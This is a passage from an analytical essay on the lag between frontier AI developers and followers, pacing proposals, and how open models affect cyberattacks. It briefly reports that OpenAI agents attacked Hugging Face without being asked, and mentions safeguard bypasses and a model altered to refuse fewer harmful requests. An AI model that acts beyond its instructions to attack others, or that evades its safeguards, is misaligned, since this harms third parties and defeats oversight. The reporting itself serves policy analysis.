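The loss to followers may be smaller than these percentages suggest. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from its roughly 13 million exchanges with Claude. At that length, the 180 million messages in Anthropic's September report would contain about 1.4 trillion tokens. A 99% cut would still leave the five companies a total of 14 billion, and about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Hiding a model's reasoning makes each token less useful, especially in mathematics, where the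 visible answer may be a single number. It protects programming less, because customers still see the model's code and actions, and can test whether the code works. Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around its defences.

By late November, Chinese developers were showing signs of trouble. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report of unused computing capacity in Asia. The Information reported that hidden reasoning was making things difficult for DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models' lag of three to six months could grow to nine months, but this is a projection.

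The delays at Z.ai fit the evidence from GPT-3 that compute is the hardest input to replace. They came too early to show the rule's full effect, because existing providers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Some data centres may have cut off Chinese customers in advance. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that earlier in November, Nvidia had told operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies.

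ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is a better test of distillation's effect alone, because it stopped distilling by choice before the new restrictions. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil other developers' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but was unlikely to let ByteDance overtake the leaders. The Information instead attributed the decision to fear of the White House's reaction. Zhang acknowledged that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. This supports the view that distillation matters even to a company with plenty of money and talent, but it does not show how many months distillation saves.

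The models released in the autumn provide little evidence about the effect of either restriction. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a short lag when it came out in early November, but Moonshot had probably collected most of the data and done much of the training before the restrictions tightened. Models that start training after February 2027 will be a better test. The defences against distillation are the more likely cause if companies with enough chips also fall behind, while restricted access to compute is more likely if only companies that relied on rented chips do.

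## What happens to the gap when the leaders slow down

If the leading developers slowed down, the others would tend to slow down too as they drew closer. Part of their speed comes from distilling the leaders' models and copying their methods, and they gain less from this as the gap narrows. They therefore might not catch up and pass the leaders as soon as their present speed would suggest.

### A model of catching up

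In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed a model in which technology spreads faster the further its users are behind the best available. A version for AI developers adds the follower's own research:

follower's speed = a + b · gap

Here a is the progress the follower would make without help from the leader, and b is the rate at which fast following closes the gap. If the frontier advances at speed g, the gap stops changing when both developers move equally fast, which happens at

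gap = (g − a) / b

The lag is this gap divided by g. The numbers here are illustrative, but the gap and the frontier's speed are close to those in Epoch AI's data. Suppose the frontier gains 15 index points a year, the follower would gain 5 on its own, and the gap is steady at 7.5 points. Then b is 1.33 a year, or about 11% of the gap each month, and the lag is six months. The table shows what happens if the frontier's speed changes while a and b stay the same.

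| Frontier's speed (points a year) | Gap after one year | Gap in the long run | Lag in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 months |
| 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6 months |
| 10 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 months |
| 5 | 2.0 | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 |
| 0 | Follower is ahead | Follower is ahead | Follower draws level in about 10 months |

If the leader slows from 15 points a year to 10, its lead in points halves, but the follower never overtakes it. The follower can pass the leader only if the leader's speed falls below the follower's pace, *a*. If the frontier instead moves twice as fast, the lag grows by only six or seven weeks, but the gap in points becomes 2.5 times as large.

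If the leader stops completely, the follower is at first still gaining 15 points a year, two-thirds of which comes from fast following. Its speed drops towards 5 points a year as the gap closes, so it takes 9.9 months to make up a six-month lag rather than six. Once level, the follower has nobody ahead to learn from, and at 5 points a year it would need another 18 months to build a lead as large as the gap it closed.

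The gap depends as much on the strength of fast following as on the leader's speed. If b halves while the frontier keeps gaining 15 points a year, the gap and the lag both double, to 15 points and 12 months. They grow slowly, taking about a year to get halfway to those values.

The main difficulty in applying the model is that today's lag does not reveal a. Each row below fits a steady six-month lag.

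| Follower's own pace (a) | Share of its progress from fast following | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 87% | 13.9 months |
| 5 points a year | 67% | 9.9 months |
| 10 points a year | 33% | 7.3 months |

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar model in which growing compute and better AI also speed up research. If the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, 81% of its progress at the start comes from the leader. But Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the 81% follows from assumptions rather than measurement. In a simpler version with constant speeds, raising the lag from four months to eight lowers the share from 94% to 58%.

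### Limits that everyone meets and limits that only some meet

A slowdown can change a and b as well as g, depending on its cause. If new ideas become harder for everyone to find, the follower's own research slows along with the leader's. Halving both speeds in the example halves the gap to 3.75 points but leaves the lag at six months. If nobody could discover anything new, followers could still copy the leaders' existing methods, and the gap would halve about every six months.

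A limit that only the leaders hit is more favourable to followers. For instance, the largest developers may become unable to take a bigger share of the world's chips, while a company with a tenth of their compute can still expand. Then g falls and a does not, as in the table of frontier speeds above. The intuition about catching up works best in this case.

The US restrictions of autumn 2026 do the opposite, because they limit only followers. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI compute through remote access to foreign data centres and another fifth from smuggled chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects that obstacles to distillation will slow the smaller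 releases between flagship models, because these releases depend on post-training. Limits on remote compute should hurt the large pretraining runs behind the flagships more. In the model, blocking distillation mainly lowers b, and withholding chips mainly lowers a.

There are early signs of both effects. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, an unnamed source said that safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. Another source said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute. However, Moonshot has attributed Kimi K3's gains to its own architectural changes, which would mean a higher value of a and less dependence on the leaders.

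Suppose the restrictions halved both a and b. The leaders could then halve their speed, to 7.5 points a year, and still be 7.5 points ahead. The followers' lag would grow to a year. Restrictions on followers can therefore give the leaders room to slow down, if they choose to.

### Convergence under diminishing returns

A follower might also catch up without any slowdown at the frontier, if the leaders gain less and less from each increase in compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leader whose training spending grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Each year, better chips multiply the compute a dollar buys by 1.4, and better algorithms multiply effective compute by a further 2.8. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

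Gundlach and colleagues measure performance by loss, a model's average error in predicting text, and use a published scaling law:

loss = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is effective compute. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can remove, and a tenfold increase in compute removes only 30% of the rest. The leader approaches the floor first and then has little left to gain. The table applies the formula to two developers that start with the same budget.

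| Years since the start | Removable loss left, fixed budget | Removable loss left, growing budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 44% | 21 points |
| 3.3 | 50% | 26% | 24 points |
| 10 | 12% | 2% | 10 points |
| 20 | 1% | 0% | 1 point |

The difference peaks after 3.3 years. Under an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, it peaks after nearly a decade. A later halt in the leader's spending growth changes little. If spending stopped growing after five years, the difference after ten years would be about 8 points instead of 10.

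By year ten, the leader trains with over 300,000 times as much compute, and the meek developer has only reached the level the leader had 4.8 years earlier. The two converge in the sense that the gap in loss shrinks, but the lag in time keeps growing.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in ability. For example, a model may have to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict a few digits correctly. They are also unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach models skills beyond imitating human text. Their evidence from benchmarks is mixed. Models sold at a fixed low price were quickly catching up with the best ones, but the gap seemed constant or growing when the researchers used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute.

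*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, narrows the claim considerably. It proves that the gap must eventually vanish on any scale with a maximum, such as a percentage score. On a scale without a maximum, the gap generally persists unless performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

The time horizon shows why this matters. Suppose a task has many steps and fails if any of them fails. The table gives the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success.

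| Error rate per step | Leader's task length | Follower's task length |
|---|---|---|
| Leader 0.5%, follower 1% | 138 steps | 69 steps |
| Leader 0.05%, follower 0.1% | 1,386 steps | 693 steps |

From the first row to the second, the difference in accuracy per step shrinks tenfold, but the difference in task length grows tenfold. Someone who checks an agent's work every few steps would hardly notice the leader's advantage in the second row, while someone who wants to delegate a long project would notice it more than in the first. A developer with a fixed budget also keeps falling further behind on indexes whose scores rise with the logarithm of compute, as ECI scores roughly do.

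In chess, extra computing power still matters in some contests but not in others. A program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so more computing power no longer helps against people, but a stronger program may still beat a weaker one. Similarly, where a contract or a market goes to the best model, even a tiny advantage can be worth a great deal.

*Meek Models* therefore gives good reason to expect that any fixed ability will become cheap, but not that followers will catch up at the frontier. It also underestimates companies such as Moonshot, because their budgets are neither tiny nor fixed. But it assumes that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms. If the leaders keep their methods secret, convergence will take longer, even when ability is measured on a scale with a maximum.

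### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

A developer can slow down by limiting the inputs to its research or by withholding the outputs. ChinaTalk examined both options for American developers in December 2026. It estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. It calls the benefit of following closely "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. Halving b in the catch-up model also doubles the lag. But a follower with no help (b = 0) would fall further behind every year, so ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months still depends on some knowledge spreading.

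Limiting inputs, such as compute or the use of AI in research, slows the frontier itself. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose part of their lead as a result, but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. For example, under the lag formula from the comparison of Chinese and American compute, a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of 13.2 months if methods improve 2.5-fold a year. If the leaders give up half their compute, their advantage falls to eightfold and their lead shrinks by a quarter, to 9.9 months.

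That calculation assumes a single cut, after which the leaders' compute grows as before. A cap that stopped this growth would shrink their lead further every year. If a follower's compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would close a 16-fold gap in 21 months. Chinese developers are unlikely to manage this while they are short of chips, but the leaders' safety margin under a long-lasting cap depends on that shortage continuing.

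Delaying releases has a different effect because the leaders' private models keep improving. Suppose followers can learn only from released models and are six months behind the best one. If the leaders start holding each model back for an extra six months, then in the long run followers will still be six months behind the best public model, but 12 months behind the best private one. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that release delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it.

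The public record would be misleading during the change. If the leaders released nothing new for six months, the public gap in the example would shrink from 7.5 points to 2, while the private gap would grow to 9.5.

In practice, followers also learn about unreleased models through staff moves, theft and rumours, so their lag behind the private models would grow by less than six months. Long delays could also cost the leaders revenue they need for chips, although ChinaTalk argues that the lost sales would not necessarily go to Chinese companies.

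Drafting also gives a leader little protection against a close rival. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company like OpenAI makes most of its progress through its own research, so its *a* is close to *g* and it barely slows when Anthropic does. A company that delays can therefore lose nearly the full length of the delay relative to its peers, even if American companies as a group lose much less relative to followers.

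### The pacing proposals

This competition is one reason people in the industry have asked for coordinated action. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Their letter, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

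In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked for a slowdown, though not a halt. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks.

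The plan has three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

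Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's government dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

Amodei argues that if China doesn't slow down too, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. The catch-up model suggests that this limit is too strict. In the model, a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than the original lag, and one that only slows down may never lose its lead. In Gan's scenario, a leader that normally spends half its compute on capability research could cut that share to just under 1% and still stay ahead. If it cut the share to 0.5% and put more compute into safety research, the follower could overtake it after about 20 months. These thresholds depend on Gan's estimate, which relies heavily on assumptions, that the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's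 pace under equal conditions, so they don't justify such a deep cut in practice.

A larger lead may not persuade governments to slow down. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be, nobody had a clear answer. Qian infers from current policy that the answer is "the larger, the better". If so, the United States might not slow down even if chip controls gave it room to.

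### Anthropic's six-week delay

In a second essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

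According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale development, but has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

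*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures would gain. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for the waiting periods assume that the rule applies the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
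| 14-day wait | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because researchers can keep testing ideas and improving existing models during it. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but even a delay several times as long would hardly affect the gap. In the illustrative model, the leader loses 1.6 of its 7.5 points from a complete six-week halt, but only about 0.1 from losing three days' progress. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and directly slows research feedback.

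Critics object that the measures are too small and hard to check. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can confirm when training begins. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market filing. The filing makes the delay more likely to be real, since false statements to investors carry legal risk, but it also means that part of the November announcement was already public.

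Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi thinks this danger is smaller than Amodei suggests and doubts that Chinese companies would advance the frontier far on their own. In the model, this means that a is low. The evidence that Chinese developers depend on American models gives this claim some support, but the claim is less convincing for a pause of many years, because a follower's own pace can rise.

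### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Factories would keep making chips during a pause in AI research. When the pause ended, developers could immediately train much larger models, so critics of a pause expect a sudden jump in capabilities that might be more dangerous than steady progress.

Whitfill and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the jump. Suppose a leader stops both training and experiments for a year while its stock of chips grows fivefold. Its models' time horizon would normally have grown about 4.1-fold that year. After the pause, training with the old methods on five times the compute would lengthen the horizon 2.1-fold, which recovers half of the missed doublings. The extra chips would also allow more experiments, so methods would improve unusually fast and recover much of the rest. The pause would still provide a year for safety work at a fixed level of capability,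 but it might delay later capabilities by much less than a year.

The size of the jump depends on how many chips companies buy during the pause. Investors would have less reason to pay for new data centres if developers could not train larger models, though demand from existing customers would still support some construction. Governments could also keep a limit on research compute when the pause ends and raise it gradually. The AI Futures Project favours such limits over Amodei's proposal to block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities.

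More chips also help a follower that breaks an agreement. In Gan's scenario, the United States and China both pause, so the gap between them stays fixed, but compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes research at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it waits one year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two, it needs 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a violation would catch it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later. A long pause therefore needs either inspections that get faster as it continues or a limit on the growth of compute.

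## What spreading capabilities change if the frontier stands still

AI's effects on the world would keep changing even if AI progress stalled, because not everyone with a use for today's best systems has them or uses them as well as possible. More developers would reach the frontier, running costs would fall, users would learn to get more from the same models, and organisations would go on adopting them.

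### Lower prices and better use of the same models

The price of the cheapest model with GPT-4-level performance fell 50-fold in three years, from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in mid-2026, according to Mozilla figures in Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026). Mozilla attributes much of this to open models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's, which forced competitors to cut prices in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. That pressure would continue in a stall, because followers would catch up with the leaders and compete for the same customers. But if methods also stopped improving, costs would fall more slowly. Better chips alone, at 49% more performance per dollar each year, would cut them only 3.3-fold in three years.

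A model that catches up with a frontier model can be far cheaper to use. On hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, UK AISI paid about $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Developers can also improve a model without repeating its pretraining. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques such as better prompts, access to tools and small amounts of extra training. Most of the techniques improved performance at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of what the original run cost.

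A more recent example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026. It has the same base model as June's GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai attributing every gain to post-training. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* gives Z.ai's results.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
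| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in 2 hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in 6 hours | 39 | 130 |

On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed about a quarter more tasks when given three times as much time, and GLM-5.2 completed about a third more. Post-training more than tripled the number of completed tasks. Z.ai reported these figures itself and trained the model on similar tasks, so they may overstate the gain on real work.

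A model's capabilities also depend on its harness, the software around it that provides tools, divides up the work and checks the results. In July 2026 the co-founder of the security company Semgrep said that the harness had made more difference in the company's tests than the choice of model, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. Iozzo found in *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that open models trailed Claude Opus on harder software, but that a good harness closed most of the gap.

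If the frontier stands still, these techniques mainly help developers and users who are still below it. Any clear improvement they brought to the leaders' best systems would mean the frontier had not stalled.

### Attacks with cheap open models

Cybersecurity can change a lot without a new frontier model. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers had combined software meant for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some of the attacks put services out of action or breached systems.

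The attackers looked for leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems, not new weaknesses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. But they could now attack more quickly and persistently at low cost. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC had forecast that, up to 2027, AI would mostly strengthen existing methods of attack, and that most groups would adapt commercial and open models instead of building their own. Such attacks could therefore keep increasing during a stall, as more criminals acquire the tools. Withholding open weights would not have prevented all the attacks already seen, since some attackers used hosted models.

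Open models can also do more difficult work. Fixes for flaws in open-source software are often public before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix and target people who still have the old version. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The same approach failed on Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of spending. The Firefox attacks also relied on a previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

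In July, Semgrep's co-founder said no open model was close to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, at building working attacks. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) that Anthropic later tested the open model GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, where it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so on this test an open model had nearly caught up in about five months.

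A harder task still separated open models from the best closed ones. The security company Hacktron gave five models a working attack on PHP, a programming language that about 69% of websites use, and asked them to adapt it to a test server. Hacktron's *php2shell* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 failed after more than 20 hours, and two other open models made less progress. This is one task, but it may help explain why nobody had found convincing evidence of mass attacks on the PHP flaws by late October. Hacktron also points out that stolen data is hard to sell and that criminals risk prison, so the number of attacks depends on more than what models can do.

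### Safeguards on hosted models and downloadable weights

The safeguards on hosted models, such as monitoring and blocking requests, are far from perfect. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to bypass them in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But a company that learns of a weakness in a hosted model can fix it for every user, which it cannot do for copies that people have downloaded.

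Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. Once Z.ai published the weights, those restrictions no longer applied to people who ran the model themselves. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers then altered a copy so that it refused fewer harmful requests but could still do most of its normal tasks.

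Safeguards can also obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents, Claude's safeguards blocked its analysis as a suspected attack, so the company used open models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Some of these companies benefit commercially from open models, but Hugging Face's experience supports their argument. Developers of closed models could reduce the problem by giving verified defenders fuller access.

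While the frontier advances, its strongest capabilities are available mostly through hosted models. If the frontier stopped advancing and developers kept publishing weights, open models would eventually match it. Safeguards on hosted models could still deter careless or unskilled users, but determined attackers could get the same capabilities from open models.

### The lag as time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that governments cannot indefinitely keep a dangerous capability from spreading, because the cost of reproducing it falls every year. If nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, Toner writes, inspectors could at first monitor a few large facilities, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Controls on AI misuse would likewise become more invasive and less effective over time.

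Toner therefore proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, or help power grid operators improve their security. Many of these measures don't require AI. Society can lengthen the buffer by temporarily delaying open releases or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI systems.

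Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, and that new techniques could suddenly make public models much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 and the harness results show that this is a real possibility. If a new harness made a year-old open model dangerous, there would be no buffer, because anyone could already have the weights. Toner also doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

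Leading AI developers may be able to defend against dangers because they encounter them first. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, suggest that the largest developers could use their stronger models to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. They warn that this may not work where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biotechnology. Toner accepts that better models can help but considers them only one part of preparation.

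Firefox provides the best evidence for the leaders' advantage. Mozilla reports in *The zero-days are numbered* that, with early access to Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release. The effort spread to other software. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview.

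Finding flaws protects people only if someone fixes them and users install the update. Anthropic told maintainers of open-source projects about an estimated 530 serious flaws, but only 75 had been fixed by 22 May, according to Aspen Digital. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* notes that in June, Anthropic's public list showed 97 fixes for 1,596 reported vulnerabilities. Saini points out in *Security and Vendor response* that some fixes also reach paying customers or members of private schemes before the public. The head start is therefore most useful to organisations that already have good security teams.

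### When a slower frontier helps defenders

A slowdown can give defenders more time to prepare but shorten their head start, which is the time between the frontier reaching a new level and followers reaching it. The table below sets that level 15 points above today's and uses the catch-up model with its earlier illustrative numbers. In that model, followers start six months behind and advance faster the further behind they are.

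| Frontier's speed (points a year) | Followers reach today's frontier | Frontier reaches the new level | Followers reach the new level | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 7 months | 18 months | 23 months | 5 months |
| 5 | 8 months | 36 months | 36 months | About 10 days |
| 0 | 10 months | Never | 46 months | None |

Slower progress at the frontier does little to limit the spread of capabilities the leaders already have. Even a complete halt delays followers by only about four months, because they can still use what the leaders have discovered.

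Slowing the frontier helps much more with a danger that no model poses yet. If the frontier advances 5 points a year instead of 15, society has three years instead of 18 months before followers have the capability. The extra time helps with work that people can start based on a forecast, such as replacing old equipment. But defenders who need to use the new model before attackers do would lose almost all their head start. If the leaders stopped completely, a follower would eventually reach the new level first. If that follower published its weights, attackers and defenders would get the capability on the same day.

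Defenders do better if everyone slows down. If the followers' own research also ran at half speed, the frontier would take two years to reach the new level and the head start would still be about six months. In August 2026, however, some American developers were holding back releases over security risks while Chinese developers continued to train open-weight models for cyber tasks, according to Axios.

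Restricting access to a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, preserves defenders' head start better than slowing development does, because chosen defenders can fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model.

A long stall could also favour defenders. Mozilla argues that attackers have long benefited from flaws that only months of expert work could uncover, and that they lose this advantage when AI makes every flaw easy to find. A model of fixed ability can find only a limited number of flaws in a given version of a program. If defenders search first and users install the fixes, attackers with an equally good model will find less to exploit. If the frontier keeps advancing, defenders have to search again, because each new model may find flaws that earlier ones missed. During a stall, better harnesses and longer searches would still reveal some new flaws, and programmers would introduce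 others in new code. Systems that nobody updates would become less safe, because more attackers could find their flaws.

The value of extra time therefore depends on how fast defenders work. Mozilla can adapt within months. Among the Firefox fixes that Anthropic studied, the median delay between a fix becoming public and the release of the update was 19 days, and Mozilla has since moved its smaller updates from monthly to roughly weekly. After Epoch AI's study, it also decided to stagger some fixes so that attackers see fewer useful clues at once, as Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*.

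Most organisations adapt more slowly. The NCSC's Dave Chismon says that organisational politics, more than technical difficulty, keeps defenders from adopting AI as freely as attackers do, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. A company must make sure that an automated defence won't disrupt its own business, while an attacker doesn't care about the disruption. The UK is building a national system of automated defence called Cyber Shield, but it is a five-year programme, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. A lag of about six months is far too short to build such a system, and a few extra months would hardly help. A few months could matter a great deal for basic measures such as stronger passwords and prompt updates, which the NCSC recommends doing first.

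### Slow adoption and growth from existing systems

The benefits of existing systems would also keep spreading during a stall. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption depends on how fast people and institutions can change, and that they change much more slowly than research advances. They compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods, which took decades. On this view, most of the economic effects of today's AI are still to come, whether or not the frontier advances.

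Data on businesses give this view some support. Help Net Security reports that about 89% of organisations use open AI components in their software, but only just over half of those using open models have put them into production. Developers list infrastructure costs, security and maintenance among the obstacles, and a better model would not remove these. Even closed models, which are easier to deploy, had reached only 73% of large companies in Mozilla's survey. These figures don't show how much of its work each company has changed, which matters more for growth than whether it uses AI.

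The bank Revolut has already cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. More competition for this work would lower the leading AI companies' profits but let more customers afford to use AI for it.

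The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years. Semafor's reporter argues that even if development stopped today, current capabilities could drive innovation and growth for years if there were enough data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, told Semafor that the group is not against growth, but that people have to avoid AI's risks to enjoy its benefits.

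The claim is plausible, but a pause could still reduce growth. Suppose today's systems could eventually raise a country's output by 10% and took ten years to spread. They would add about one percentage point a year to growth for a decade and nothing after that, unless the frontier kept advancing and raised the total. The 10% is invented, and the true figure depends on how much work AI can do reliably. OpenAI's agents fail at most of the longer research tasks they attempt alone, so many uses would still need human supervision.

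The effect of a stall on growth also depends on its cause. A deliberate pause in research would free chips to serve customers, which could speed up adoption, while a collapse in investment would delay the data centres that wider use requires. In either case, criminals would adapt faster than companies, so some of the harms from existing systems would probably arrive before many of the benefits.

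## How to weigh a stall, a slowdown, a steady trend and an acceleration

Benchmark trends, limits on compute and research feedback point to different futures, and the evidence is too weak to settle which will occur. Anyone planning for the next few years has to estimate how likely each one is and decide which events should change that estimate.

### The OECD's four scenarios

In February 2026 the OECD, which advises its 38 member countries on policy, published four scenarios for AI in 2030. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) draws on research published up to October 2025, interviews with nine experts in AI and robotics, and extrapolated trends. A larger group of experts then reviewed the drafts.

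To make the scenarios concrete, Hobbs and colleagues extended METR's 50% time horizons for seven kinds of task. The table gives their software figures and the historical example they chose for each scenario.

| Scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | Horizon in mid-2030 | Historical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft |
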